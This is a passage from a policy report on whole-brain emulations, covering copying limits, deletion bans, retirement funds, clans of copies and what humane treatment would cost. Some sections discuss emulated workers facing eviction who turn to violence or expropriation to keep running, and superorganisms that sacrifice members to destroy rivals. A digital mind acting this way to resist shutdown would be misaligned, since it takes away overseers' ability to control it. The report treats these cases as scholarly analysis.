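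The puzzle applies less directly to emulations than the exchange suggests. A worker with no money to spare could still enjoy its life if comfort is cheap, and a large population of such workers would not be repugnant. But if owners used fear to get more work out of them, many of the lives might be worse than not existing, and even someone who judges populations by their total welfare would want to prevent them. How strong the moral objection to a cap is therefore depends on how employers would treat the extra copies.

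Hughes's position resembles the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." They object that a strict version would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Hughes did not go that far, since he wanted policy to make whoever exists in the future as happy as possible. But he still has to explain why a good life counts for nothing until someone has decided to create it.

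A temporary limit might be easier for both sides to accept. Bostrom and Shulman observe that on total views, it doesn't matter where or when good lives occur. If a pause in copying gave a government time to build institutions that could protect a larger population later, the pause might reduce total wellbeing only slightly. Hanson would have more reason to object to a permanent cap.

The freedom to create is separate from the interests of those created. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers an imaginary company, OpenMind, that creates a digital mind called Emma. Having children is an important part of a worthwhile life for many humans, but creating Emma does not have that value for OpenMind. The company also recognizes that she could endanger humanity, and that guarding against this would mean restricting her own freedom to reproduce. The contrast with parenthood works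 well as an argument against a firm that wants more staff, but it is weaker against an emulation that wants the company of another like itself.

### Recent proposals

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns AI systems in general, and much of it is about whether to create digital minds at all. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, participants suggested that copying could become the main way of producing digital minds unless regulation restricted it. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) links the prospect of mass creation to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's 2021 call for a global moratorium on research that might produce artificial experience.

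*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* favors a temporary ban on creating digital minds. Possible conditions for lifting it include reliable ways to monitor their welfare, agreement among experts about which systems count, and institutions that can protect their basic interests. The essay argues on practical grounds that prevention, though difficult, would be much easier than protection. A complete ban would keep emulated workers from being exploited by keeping them from existing, which would also rule out any good lives they might have had.

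Other proposals would allow digital minds to be created under certain conditions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum standards for sentient digital minds, including the ability to express their interests, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave. These standards would restrict the kinds of minds that could be created but permit any number of copies that met them.

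One numerical limit on copying comes from AI agents. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines 627 clauses and singles out one that would let an agent spend at most 2 percent of its daily computing allowance on replicating itself. Anything beyond routine maintenance would also need approval from at least 70 percent of the agents in charge of resources. For an emulation, the 2 percent limit might do little, because copying a file takes far less computing than running the copy. The vote would restrict copying more, and it would let existing agents control who could join them. If those agents worked in the same trade as the new copy, they would have a reason to refuse it.

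*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organizations register each copy of an AI agent when it is made, because agents can replicate too quickly for anyone to decide each case separately. The responsible person or company could be liable for what an unregistered copy did, and registered agents might have to report any unregistered ones they met. A government could tie a permit or endowment requirement to the same register. Enforcement would still depend on finding illegal copies, and the paper acknowledges that registration cannot stop someone from copying a publicly available model onto hardware outside the system and can only reduce what that copy obtains from those inside.

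### When one jurisdiction allows copying

For emulated labor, the copies outside the system may need little from those inside except customers. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 workers worldwide in the earlier example live in a jurisdiction that cuts its number to 100. Employers elsewhere start another 100 copies. The world still has 1,000 workers, so the wage stays at 2.21 units. The jurisdiction has lost half its jobs, its remaining workers earn no more than before, and a permit to copy there is worth nothing.

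A wider agreement raises the wage but also the reward for staying out. If nearly every jurisdiction joins and the worldwide total falls to 500, the price rises to 4.42 units. The first employer in a jurisdiction outside the agreement can then make a profit of 2.20 units on every hour it sells. More employers follow until the price returns to about 2.21 units. Clans that limited their own copying would face the same problem with rival clans.

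A local limit on copying protects payments from a public fund better than it protects wages. If a jurisdiction pays its residents from a tax on land, foreign copies do not reduce each resident's share unless they can move in. A jurisdiction that controlled both copying and immigration could therefore support a small emulated population well above subsistence, even while its residents lost work to cheaper competitors abroad.

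To protect emulated workers' wages as well, a jurisdiction would have to keep out work by unlicensed foreign copies. That might be possible for jobs that are hard to move abroad. But a contract drafted abroad can arrive by email, and the recipient cannot tell from the document how many copies of its author exist.

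## What would limits on deletion and guaranteed slow-speed retirement achieve?

Some of the copies that drafted such a contract may have been deleted before it arrived. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects many of the tasks given to short-lived copies to last about one subjective hour. A law could forbid employers to delete these copies, or make employers pay for their retirement. The cost of either rule depends almost entirely on whether a copy must keep running after its task, and at what speed.

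### Why employers would want short-lived copies

An employer who ends a copy after its shift saves the cost of running it while it rests. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a method that would save more. The employer saves the worker's state at regular intervals and picks the state in which it was most productive. Whenever a short task comes in, the employer starts a copy from that state, lets it finish, and deletes it, which frees the hardware for another fresh copy. Every task then gets a worker who is rested and not yet bored. If a job needs background knowledge, one copy studies first, and the employer saves its new state and runs copies from it for each part of the job.

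Shulman thinks that running short-lived copies of a worker at its best might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Suppose, for example, that a worker at its best produces 1.5 times its average hourly output. A long-lived worker who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen does eight hours of average work in 24 hours of hardware time. In the same hardware time, 24 copies at their best, each running for an hour, do the equivalent of 36 hours of average work, or 4.5 times as much.

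Training offers a further gain, which Shulman considers more important because it accumulates. A firm could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. It could also test changes to the emulation software itself, most of which would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Deletion would free the firm's hardware for the next experiment.

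### Deletion, storage and slow running

Deletion destroys the copy's final state, so nobody can run it again. Storage keeps that state as a file. The copy experiences nothing while stored, but someone could restart it from where it stopped. A copy that is run slowly goes on living, and its hardware cost falls in proportion to its speed.

If a ban on deletion allowed storage, employers would keep nearly all of their gain, because storing an emulation frees its hardware just as deleting it does. According to *The Age of Em*, emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. If keeping each file cost as much as running an emulation for five minutes, which is probably too high, storage would add 8 percent to the cost of a one-hour task and 1 percent to the cost of an eight-hour task. The advantage in the example would fall from 4.5 times to about 4.2 times.

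A ban on deletion would still let an employer store a copy and never restart it, which is no better for the copy than deletion. A useful storage rule would need a restart date and money to pay for the running time. It would also have to cover resets. An employer could keep one worker running all day and return it to its morning state every hour. The program would never stop, but each reset would destroy an hour of someone's life as surely as deletion would.

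Storing workers instead of deleting them also exposes them to theft. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy could secretly make millions more and use torture to force them to work. A firm that hires for one-hour tasks would accumulate many stored files that could be stolen. Some workers might reasonably prefer deletion, so a ban should probably restrict employers but still let workers choose to be deleted. Hanson expects that emulations will usually have a right to suicide anyway.

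### Is ending a copy a death?

The case for banning deletion depends partly on what a copy loses when it is deleted. Shulman says many people who have considered the question agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that identity is not what matters in survival. Parfit thought what matters is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as a memory of yesterday or an intention formed this morning. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so a woman of seventy can be continuous with the child she was at seven, even if she has forgotten that time.

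Suppose an employer saves a worker at nine, runs a copy until ten, deletes it, and starts another copy from the nine o'clock file. The new copy shares the deleted copy's past up to nine but nothing after that. If a shared past is enough for survival, the deleted copy survives and has lost only an hour. If survival requires someone who carries on from its last moment, the deleted copy does not survive, and Relation R is less reassuring than it first appears.

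Hanson favors comparing deletion to lost memory. In his 1994 essay, some people treat the end of a copy as not much worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk, and he expected evolution to favor people with that attitude. In the book, emulations see a short-lived copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. His prediction about who would multiply may well be correct, but it does not show that their view of deletion would be right, since employers would copy people who accepted deletion whether or not it was a death.

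Surveys of philosophers show no consensus on a related case, Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys someone's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, in which more than a third of faculty accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer the view that the person dies. In 2020, a wider group favored death over survival by 40 percent to 35. But the person who steps out of the teletransporter remembers everything up to the last moment, whereas nobody remembers a deleted copy's final hour, so the case is closer to moving an emulation from one computer to another. Shulman notes that the question covers a person's future descendants but not sibling copies.

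Each view would lead to quite different laws. If ending a copy is a death, one machine running one-hour tasks without a break causes 8,760 deaths in a subjective year, and a legislature would have to forbid the practice or justify permitting it. It would also have to decide whether transfers between machines count, since many philosophers would apparently regard those as deaths too. If the copy loses only memories, the harm grows with the time since the last save. Losing an hour is trivial, unlike losing ten years, so a one-day limit on that time might be enough.

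The law could also permit deletion when the worker consents. Shulman points out that someone who regards deletion as death might still accept it for a cause, as some soldiers accept death for their country, as long as other copies take up her projects. He expects groups of related copies with this attitude to do very well in an unregulated market. But the worker consents before copying, and the copy may feel differently an hour later. The law could let each copy change its mind at the end of its task and go into storage instead. Employers would still select workers whose copies never used this right, and Shulman describes how they could test and train copies for such motives, so a low rate of refusal would prove little.

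A compulsory final save looks like the best rule under this much uncertainty. It costs little, it prevents almost all of the loss if memories are what matter, and it leaves a chance of reviving a copy that would otherwise have died.

### What retirement would cost

In the io9 interview, Hanson said it could be affordable to retire a copy to a slow life of leisure instead of ending it. He did not give a price there, so the calculations that follow are this report's own.

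Suppose that investments double every month, in line with the economy Hanson describes. With 730 hours in a month, the return is about 0.00095 an hour (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 730). The fund that pays for permanent retirement is then:

fund = retirement speed ÷ hourly return

Speed here is a multiple of the human rate, and the fund is in the same units as before.

| | Human speed | A thousandth of human speed |
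|---|---|---|
| Fund needed | 1,050 units | 1.05 units |
| Share of a 50-year career's running cost | 0.24% | 0.00024% |
| Compared with the cost of an eight-hour task | 131 times | 13% |
| Subjective time per calendar year | 8,760 hours | 8.8 hours |

A 50-year career takes 438,000 subjective hours of hardware, so even retirement at full human speed adds very little to that total. Because the return is so high, a fund that supported retirement at human speed forever would cost only about a quarter of a unit more than one that lasted a year.

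The guarantee adds more to the hourly wage when a career is shorter. The worker in the original wage example has 5,000 paid hours, and a human-speed retirement would raise its hourly wage of 2.21 units by 0.21, or almost 10 percent. At a tenth of human speed, the increase would be about 1 percent, which a jurisdiction could probably sustain even if its neighbors offered no such guarantee.

Copies made for a single task are the hard case. Continuing the earlier example, the next table compares their output per unit of hardware with that of a long-lived worker who works eight hours and rests for sixteen. It assumes that a copy stays at its peak throughout a one-hour task, but that its performance averages out over an eight-hour one.

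| What happens after the task | One-hour task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 4.5 times | 3.0 times |
| Storage | 4.2 times | 3.0 times |
| Permanent retirement at a thousandth of human speed | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Permanent retirement at human speed | 0.004 times | 0.02 times |

A duty to retire every copy at human speed would wipe out the gain from using short-lived copies, and employers would go back to long-lived workers. An eight-hour copy becomes the more expensive choice once its retirement runs faster than about 1/66 of human speed. At a thousandth of human speed, employers would keep about a third of their extra output on one-hour tasks and five-sixths of it on eight-hour tasks, so short-lived copies would remain common. But each copy would get less than nine hours of leisure in a calendar year. Hanson expects the whole emulation era to last only a year or two,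 so a copy might experience less than a day of retirement before it ends. A guarantee slow enough for employers to keep using short-lived copies would therefore give those copies almost no retirement.

Delaying retirement partly solves the cost problem. If the employer stores an eight-hour copy and invests 1.05 units for it, ten monthly doublings turn the money into about 1,075 units, enough to restart the copy at human speed and run it permanently. This adds only 13 percent to the cost of the task. If eight-hour copies did all the work and every one of them retired this way, about one machine in nine would eventually be running a retiree. But this works only if growth continues at the same rate and someone keeps the promise ten months later, when the economy is a thousand times larger.

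A government could also guarantee one retirement for each saved worker and none for the copies made from it. A human-speed retirement would cost about a tenth of a unit per task if spread over 10,000 eight-hour tasks. This would be a good arrangement if the copies lost only some memories when they ended, but if each copy was a separate person, it would leave 10,000 people unprotected.

### Retiring workers who have become obsolete

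Long-lived workers also face deletion once they can no longer pay for their hardware. In *“Evicting” Brain Emulations* (November 2008), Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer named Alice living in one of Google's server farms. A new programming language replaces the one they know, and copies of Bob, who has trained in it, offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them. Shulman asked whether they would comply peacefully or use politics and violence to take the money they needed to survive, perhaps with help from other emulations expecting the same fate.

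Hanson answered the next day in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He argued that people in poor cultures had often accepted killing and starvation, and that emulations might accept eviction in the same way. If emulations were not slaves, whoever lent them hardware might have to guarantee a minimum quality of retirement, perhaps "immortality in some cheap slow-speed virtual reality." But he thought cultures that could avoid such guarantees and still have few revolts would have a substantial competitive advantage. His suggestions for preventing revolts included using tracking devices that could disable a body due for repossession, and having other copies of the same mind own the hardware and switch it off.

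The arithmetic does not support a substantial advantage where careers are long. At a thousandth of human speed, retiring a million Alices would cost about as much as running them all for one more subjective hour. Google would lose more than that if the Alices stopped work for an afternoon, and tracking devices also cost money. Hanson's point is stronger for task copies and for workers whose skills go out of date quickly. Shulman expected repeated waves of such replacements, which would shorten careers and raise the share of pay spent on retirement.

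A ban on deletion alone would not have helped the Alices much. By the time they need money for hardware, they have no income and their employer may be losing business too, so the fund would have to exist before they became obsolete.

### Low returns, war and revolution

Hanson said in the io9 interview that the two main obstacles to indefinite retirement were low interest rates and upheavals such as revolutions or wars. The lower the interest rate, the larger the fund needed to pay for retirement. At 5 percent a year, permanent retirement at human speed would cost about 175,000 units, or 40 percent of the running cost of a 50-year career. Even at a thousandth of human speed, it would cost 175 units, which is 22 times the cost of an eight-hour task.

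Existing retirees could survive a fall in returns by slowing down. If the return on a fund of 1,050 units fell to 5 percent a year, the fund could still pay for about 1/167 of human speed, or 52 subjective hours a year. A guarantee of continued life could therefore withstand a fall in returns that would break a guarantee of a particular speed.

Slowing down offers no protection against war, because wars happen in calendar time. If the chance of a collapse that ends all retirements is 1 percent each month, the expected wait is 100 months. In that time, a retiree at human speed would live more than eight subjective years, but one at a thousandth of that speed would live about three days. The slow retiree might do better to spend its 1.05 units at once on about an hour at human speed. Living through the same hour at the slower rate would take about 44 days, so slow retirement makes sense only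 if it is likely to last longer than that.

### Who would hold the fund?

If a worker holds its own retirement fund, creditors can claim the money, and an employer can cut the worker's pay until it has to spend the fund. An employer might go bankrupt, or move abroad and leave its retirees behind. A lender that keeps whatever remains when a retiree stops running has a motive to shut it down early. An independent trustee seems safer, especially if it owns hardware as well as financial assets, because hardware rents could rise faster than the fund grows.

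Someone would also need to monitor the trustee. For a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed, a week-long court case would last ten minutes, and the retiree could lose its fund before it finished reading the notice. Each group of retirees would therefore need a guardian who ran fast enough to object, and the guardian should be paid from the fund.

Large retirement funds would also be tempting to seize. Shulman argued in 2008 that political and violent power depends more on numbers, abilities and weapons than on legal ownership, so emulated workers facing eviction would probably expropriate whoever held the capital unless someone could reliably control them. He was writing about human investors, but slow retirees would be even less able to defend their property. Hanson argued in 1994 that such takeovers are rare within integrated societies, and compared the fear of them to a fear that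 our children will refuse to pay for Social Security. His argument is stronger if the workers expect to retire on the same terms, because copies that will get no retirement lack that reason to leave the fund alone.

If a jurisdiction collapses, a retiree there may lose its money, hardware and legal rights together. It is therefore safer to spread these across several jurisdictions, and retirees have less reason than workers to keep them in one place. At a thousandth of human speed, a delay of a tenth of a second feels like a ten-thousandth of a second, so retirees can live far from any city. If a retiree's fund were spread evenly across five jurisdictions, with a stored copy of the retiree in each, it would lose a fifth of its speed if one failed. If all the money disappeared but one file survived, the retiree would stay in storage until someone chose to pay to run it. The jurisdictions would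 have to agree in advance to honor the retiree's claim if another failed, and each extra file would give thieves another chance to steal the retiree and put it back to work.

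## Could clans of copies protect their own members?

The natural guardian for a slow retiree is a faster copy of the same person. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a "clan", and *The Age of Em* predicts that emulations will trust their clans more than people trust their families or even identical twins. Clans would therefore also raise money, accept liability, bargain over wages and take part in politics as units. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name, such as "John". If all the Johns could refuse bad terms together, they might need much less help from a legislature.

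### What members could do for each other

A John who is offered a long warehouse contract can look at the lives of older Johns who took the same job. Hanson thinks this would give the younger John a good picture of his own future. Human applicants never get evidence this good, since a former employee who loved the job may just have had a different temperament. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a related safeguard for alterations to a mind, in which an earlier saved version of the mind observes the effects and then approves or vetoes the change. A clan could do the same for jobs by restarting a John saved before the contract and letting him interview the John who finished it.

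Members could also pool their savings. The worker in the original wage example saves 2.4 units a day and needs 24 for a day without work. If 2 percent of a clan of 1,000 are idle on a given day, the 20 idle members need 480 units and the other 980 save 2,352. The clan can therefore support them all and still put 1,872 units aside.

This protects against individual bad luck, but the Johns all have the same skills. If a new programming language made every one of them obsolete after 100 days, as in the story of the Alices, the clan's savings would run them all at normal speed for less than eight days. Retiring them immediately would be wiser, because at the monthly doubling assumed earlier, the same money would support each John permanently at about 18 percent of human speed. A clan with members in several trades would be safer still.

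### Terms agreed before copying

A worker can bargain best before the copy exists. The original can still refuse, whereas a copy already running on an employer's hardware may not be able to send a message. A clan would therefore want a signed contract first. The contract could fix the hours, require a final save, allow regular calls to other clan members, and make the employer pay the retirement money to a trustee before any copying starts.

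Hanson describes advance contracts of this sort in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, but his example binds the worker. The copy accepts some resources at the start and agrees that its life will end when it can no longer pay to live. An advance contract gives the copy only the terms that the original had enough bargaining power to demand.

If an employer breaks the contract, the clan can refuse to supply any more Johns. The employer's loss depends on how productive the replacements are. Suppose the Johns produce 3.5 percent more per hour than the next-best clan but charge the same wage of 2.21 units. Losing them costs the employer about 0.077 units an hour, or 387,000 units over the five million paid hours of the next thousand workers. Cheating one John out of a human-speed retirement saves only 1,050 units, so the threat of a boycott should protect him. But cheating all thousand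 of them on the day they retire saves 1.05 million units, which is more than the employer would lose in a boycott, so the threat doesn't protect them.

A boycott also gives a clan less leverage the more the clan charges. If the Johns raise their wage by the full 0.077 units, the employer loses only the effort of training new staff by switching to the next clan.

### How much better than the runner-up?

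Before a clan can bargain with anyone, its members have to stop undercutting each other. If the Johns compete until their pay just covers the 2.00 units of hardware, nobody recovers the 50,000 units spent on training the first of them. Hanson expects clans that cannot coordinate internally to disappear for this reason, because they fail to cover fixed costs such as training and marketing. (In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he also has clans coordinate to show off the abilities their members share.)

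Earning more than those costs is harder, because of rival clans. In *Boost For Being Best*, which he drafted for the paperback of his book, Hanson argues that even under the most severe competition the best clan can earn the difference between its own productivity and that of the second best. To estimate the difference, he treats ability as normally distributed across ten billion people. On average the best of them is about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the runner-up is 0.147 standard deviations behind. If productivity has the same lognormal shape as wages today, then:

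output of best ÷ output of rival = e^(σ × gap)

The gap is measured in standard deviations of ability, and σ is how widely productivity varies. Hanson's estimate that the best person is four to five times as productive as the median implies a σ of roughly 0.235. At that value, the best clan is about 3.5 percent ahead of the second and 5 percent ahead of the third.

The next table compares leads of different sizes with the protection costs from the earlier examples, assuming a rival will work for 2.21 units.

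| Lead over the runner-up | Surplus per paid hour | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01 units | Retirement at a twentieth of human speed |
| 3.5% | 0.08 units | Retirement at over a third of human speed |
| 10% | 0.22 units | Retirement at human speed |
| About 45% | 1.00 unit | An eight-hour working day |

Hanson estimates that the best clan could use its surplus to take an extra 20 minutes off each day in a 70-hour week. He thinks this is too low, partly because employers will want people of certain ages, which shrinks the pool, and partly because most real distributions have thicker tails than the normal distribution. He also notes that each of the five richest people on Earth has been about 10 percent richer than the next. A similar ratio among clans would allow about an hour off a day, but the comparison is weak because fortunes depend on much besides their owners' productivity.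 His final range is two to six minutes off per working hour, on top of the breaks a worker needs to be most productive. This fits Bayesian Investor's reading of the book, which is that emulations can somewhat restrain wage competition, but less than they want.

Rival clans could try to collude. By Hanson's figures, if the best two clans agree on wages and compete only with the third, they get 30 and 10 extra minutes a day instead of 20 and none. If the third clan joins them, the same method gives 37, 17 and 7 minutes. The gains come slowly because each further rival is only slightly worse than the last. The best clan could work an eight-hour day only if the cartel included every clan that the best clan leads by less than about 45 percent. If anyone in the world could be copied, that would be thousands of clans, and the weakest would gain almost nothing from staying in.

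A clan might not spend its surplus on its members either. When a reader of the post raised this, Hanson agreed that it isn't obvious what clans would do with the money. If the trade changes and the Johns need retraining at 50,000 units each, the clan can spend 50 million units teaching all thousand of them, or spend 50,000 teaching one and replace the other 999 with copies of him. *The Age of Em* suggests that competitive clans may commit themselves to decision markets, in which speculators bet on how each option would affect the clan's profit or long-term influence. A clan run for profit would presumably replace the 999, while one that gave every John a vote probably would not.

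### Superorganisms

Shulman thinks the groups most willing to make that kind of replacement will win. The superorganisms he describes are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. That willingness lets the groups use the short-lived copies and training experiments described earlier, which workers who want to keep living would resist.

He argues that when wages barely cover subsistence, a modest productivity advantage lets one lineage outbid the rest for hardware. In the wage example, if superorganisms bid the price of hardware up by 10 percent, from 2.00 units to 2.20, a worker earning 2.21 has nothing left after paying for hardware and its share of the training. Any further rise would price it out. In an unregulated market, selection would then favor the clans that protect their members least.

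A superorganism could keep its members loyal by testing copies in staged situations, inspecting their software, and replacing each one after a short period of work, before its values could drift. The members would not need to share a philosophy. Even someone who cared only about her own future copies would have a reason to train them to care about each other. If she values two copies equally, she does best when they value each other equally too.

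Such a group would also have no trouble keeping its wages up. Shulman expects its members to refrain from excess copying without any court to make them, and so to capture the profit from their skills. Clans that wanted to protect their members would need the same discipline. But a united clan may still give its members no protection. Shulman's superorganism would spend the profit on further experiments or other projects. He also imagines one destroying a rival power and losing 90 percent of its own members in the retaliation, which it would regard as no worse than ordinary deletion and replacement.

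### Hanson's reply

Hanson doubts that anyone needs this much loyalty. He argues that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the same gains with little effort. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, without the two groups sharing values. Among emulations who agreed to their life terms in advance, selection would somewhat favor those who accept the end peacefully, but probably much less strongly than a superorganism requires.

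Hanson also thinks maintaining shared values requires large sacrifices. Shulman, as Hanson reads him, pictures values as a small file that can be installed in every part of a large system with almost no effort. Hanson replies that values may not be so easy to separate from the rest of a mind. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no way to merge what they have learned, so a group that keeps returning to one saved state gets workers who are good on average but worse at each task than the best specialist. And since evolution has already fitted humans for loyal teams, pushing them further might reduce other abilities, such as mental agility. He observes that values are much more uniform within a firm than across a nation, and expects emulated organizations to follow the same pattern at a somewhat larger scale.

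The argument about scale is persuasive, and there seems little reason to expect one superorganism to absorb everybody. The argument is less persuasive for one-hour tasks, because a copy has no time to specialize or drift, and Hanson himself expects short-lived copies to do most emulated work. He also accepts that copies of one intensely trained emulation may do all the work in some range of tasks, and that they would coordinate a bit better as a result.

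Copies also end under Hanson's alternative, but by contract instead of out of loyalty. A legislature can require every contract to include a final save, and a court can enforce that requirement, whereas a worker who wants nothing for itself is unlikely to sue.

### Consent from a million copies of one person

Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put a digital mind to work without its informed consent, if it is capable of giving it. But they do not think consent is reliably enough. An unusually compliant human can fill only one job, so employers still have to satisfy everybody else, but they could fill every job with copies of one unusually compliant emulation. If 999 of 1,000 scanned people insist on a final save and one does not, employers can choose to copy only him, and a million signed contracts may record a single person's decision. His clan would not protect its members, since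 they would all agree with him.

Employers might also select or manipulate workers so that they consent. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, digital workers may be much like slaves, though not literally slaves, and may be selected for liking their situation. Bostrom and Shulman write that someone could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological vulnerabilities and perfect an attack that would work on the entire clan. They think developers should try not to make minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

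Caplan (2016) doubts that employers would ask for consent at all. He argues that owners who have picked docile people to copy can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to see what they achieve, then threaten every other copy with horrible pain unless it achieves as much. An older John can advise a younger one because they are so similar, but an owner could use the same similarity to learn exactly how much work a John can do.

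In the comments, Peter McCluskey objected that this requires tasks to stay uniform for long periods of subjective time. A human owner who checked once a day would see ordinary workers about once every three or four years of their subjective time, much like the owner of a ship on the longest voyages of past centuries. He expected that companies that gave managers more discretion would outcompete those under close human control, and that emulated managers would feel empathy for their staff. He also asked what would stop emulations from starting their own companies.

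McCluskey is right about the timing, but an owner could run overseers at the workers' speed and choose them for docility too. And emulations can start companies only where the law lets them own things. Caplan predicts that most people won't see emulations as human, and that legal systems will follow public opinion. That is speculative, but a clan would have very little to bargain with until its members could own property and refuse to be copied.

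### What outside law a clan would need

Even with those rights, a clan would still need courts to enforce its contracts, against its own members as well as against employers who cheat all their retirees at once. Any John could leave and undersell the rest. If the clan charges 2.29 units an hour, a renegade who allows unlimited copies of himself at 2.10 can cover his hardware costs and take all the work. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to limit an individual copy's ability to sell the intellectual property it embodies, because otherwise nobody would invest in training. A broad version of this rule could trap a worker in an abusive clan. It would be safer to let members leave and work for whomever they like, but forbid them to authorize further copies. One John working 12 hours a day will not bring down the wage, as long as the rule also limits how fast he can run.

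A thief can do as much damage as a renegade, without any John's agreement. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a set of copies may earn its living from skills that one act of piracy could take, and that piracy of digital minds can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. Shulman expects the temptation to be unprecedented, because emulated labor would make up a much larger share of business costs than any software does today. Superorganisms would need protection too, because, as Hanson points out, loyalty within a clan doesn't stop other clans' copies from stealing from its members or enslaving them. Once property law exists to prevent this, applying it within the clan should take little extra effort.

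Members of a superorganism would be hard to deter from such crimes because they would accept punishment or deletion for the group's sake. Bostrom and Shulman think the law may have to aim penalties at the group's goals or at whoever created the group.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether members of a clan may agree on wages. If the Johns are a thousand separate workers, their agreement looks like collective bargaining. If each John is a business, it looks like price-fixing, and if the whole clan is one company, there are no separate parties to collude. Bostrom and Shulman count illegal price-fixing among the possible bad consequences of better coordination. The danger from a single clan is small, because on Hanson's figures competition from the runner-up clan keeps it from overcharging by more than about 3.5 percent.

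An agreement among thousands of clans might raise pay by 45 percent, enough for an eight-hour day, and customers would bear nearly all of the cost. A legislature that wanted clans to secure shorter hours would have to permit agreements on that scale. It could more easily start with agreements about final saves and the right to leave, which cost customers much less. Neither kind of agreement would bind clans in other jurisdictions, which could go on selling the same work for less.

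## How much of a worker's output would good treatment cost?

How much less they could charge depends on which protections they leave out. An employer pays mainly for running time, so a protection is cheap if the worker can enjoy it while working and expensive if it takes hours away from work. If r is the share of the hardware that does something other than work, then:

cost per hour worked = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

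The cheapest worker is a copy that works without a break and then ends, which costs 1 unit an hour. The table compares this with kinder arrangements. It includes only hardware costs and omits retirement, whose cost depends on how fast the retired worker runs and how long the career lasted.

| Protection | Share of hardware not spent on work | Units per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| No torture, pain or hunger | 0% | 1.00 |
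| Pleasant virtual surroundings | 1% (assumed) | 1.01 |
| Final save after an eight-hour task | 1% | 1.01 |
| 17 minutes of idling in an eight-hour shift | 3.5% | 1.04 |
| Hughes's 30 percent reserve | 30% | 1.43 |
| Twelve hours' work, twelve hours' rest | 50% | 2.00 |
| Eight hours' work, sixteen hours' rest | 67% | 3.00 |

The middle column also shows the share of output that an employer gives up on each machine. The price of the work rises proportionally less than the figures in the last column, because training and the entry premium add the same 0.21 units an hour in every case. The reserve, for example, would raise the price from 1.21 units to 1.64, an increase of 35 percent.

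### Comfort during working hours

Preventing hunger, pain, sickness and grime takes nothing from an emulation's output, since an emulation has an empty stomach only if someone simulates one. Hanson also lists exhaustion in the passage that Econlib reprinted, but mental fatigue presumably arises in the brain model, so preventing it requires resting the emulation, restoring it to an earlier state, or changing the model.

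A ban on torture uses no hardware, but the employer loses whatever extra work fear would have produced. Hanson and Caplan disagree about how much that would be. If threats raised output by 5 percent, the ban would reduce output more than the scenery and the final save combined.

Pleasant surroundings could distract workers. Hanson told io9 that working emulations would be wary of unfamiliar virtual worlds because these might be so engrossing that they never went back to work. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, one reader argued that workers who cared about luxury would lose out to workers who were indifferent to it. The reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being very distracting. This seems right, and an employer would probably offer attractive views but few activities.

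The 17 minutes of idling come from human workplaces. Fortune (2016) reported a National Bureau of Economic Research study in which the average American spent about 34 minutes a day at work not working. Half of that time went on eating, which an emulation can skip, leaving 17 minutes. The average was over 50 minutes when people who said they never idled were left out. Some of this idling may help people work better afterwards, so removing it may save less than the table implies.

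### The reserve and the working day

Under Hughes's rule, a copy made for an eight-hour task would run for another 3 hours and 26 minutes to pursue its own interests, which would raise its hardware cost by 43 percent.

The long-lived worker in the original wage example already has half its time off, so it would comply at no extra cost if sleep counted as free time. If sleep doesn't count and the worker sleeps for eight hours a day, it needs another 7.2 hours of free time. That leaves 8.8 hours for work and raises the cost of each working hour from 2.00 units to 2.73.

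The law would also have to specify whose time counts. Hughes's wording in Hanson and Hughes covers "all uploads", but if a court treated a clan as one upload, its retirees could use up the whole reserve and leave its workers with none.

If a worker rests sixteen hours a day, the two extra units of cost cover its continued life as well as its leisure. Each hour of work from a long-lived worker costs only 50% more with an eight-hour day than with a twelve-hour day.

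### Could better treatment pay for itself?

Better treatment pays for itself if it raises output per hour by the same percentage as it raises the cost per hour of work. Each hour would have to produce 43 percent more work to offset the 30 percent reserve, and three times as much to offset sixteen hours of daily rest.

Evidence from human work suggests that good treatment brings gains, but much smaller ones. An article from UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, claims that companies and workers have "perfectly aligned" interests in rest, because less fatigue means higher productivity and lower turnover and absenteeism. This claim is hard to turn into a number. Nekoei and colleagues (2024) estimate that burnout costs Sweden 2.3 percent of labor income. If good treatment eliminated a loss of that size, it would offset about 11 minutes off in an eight-hour shift.

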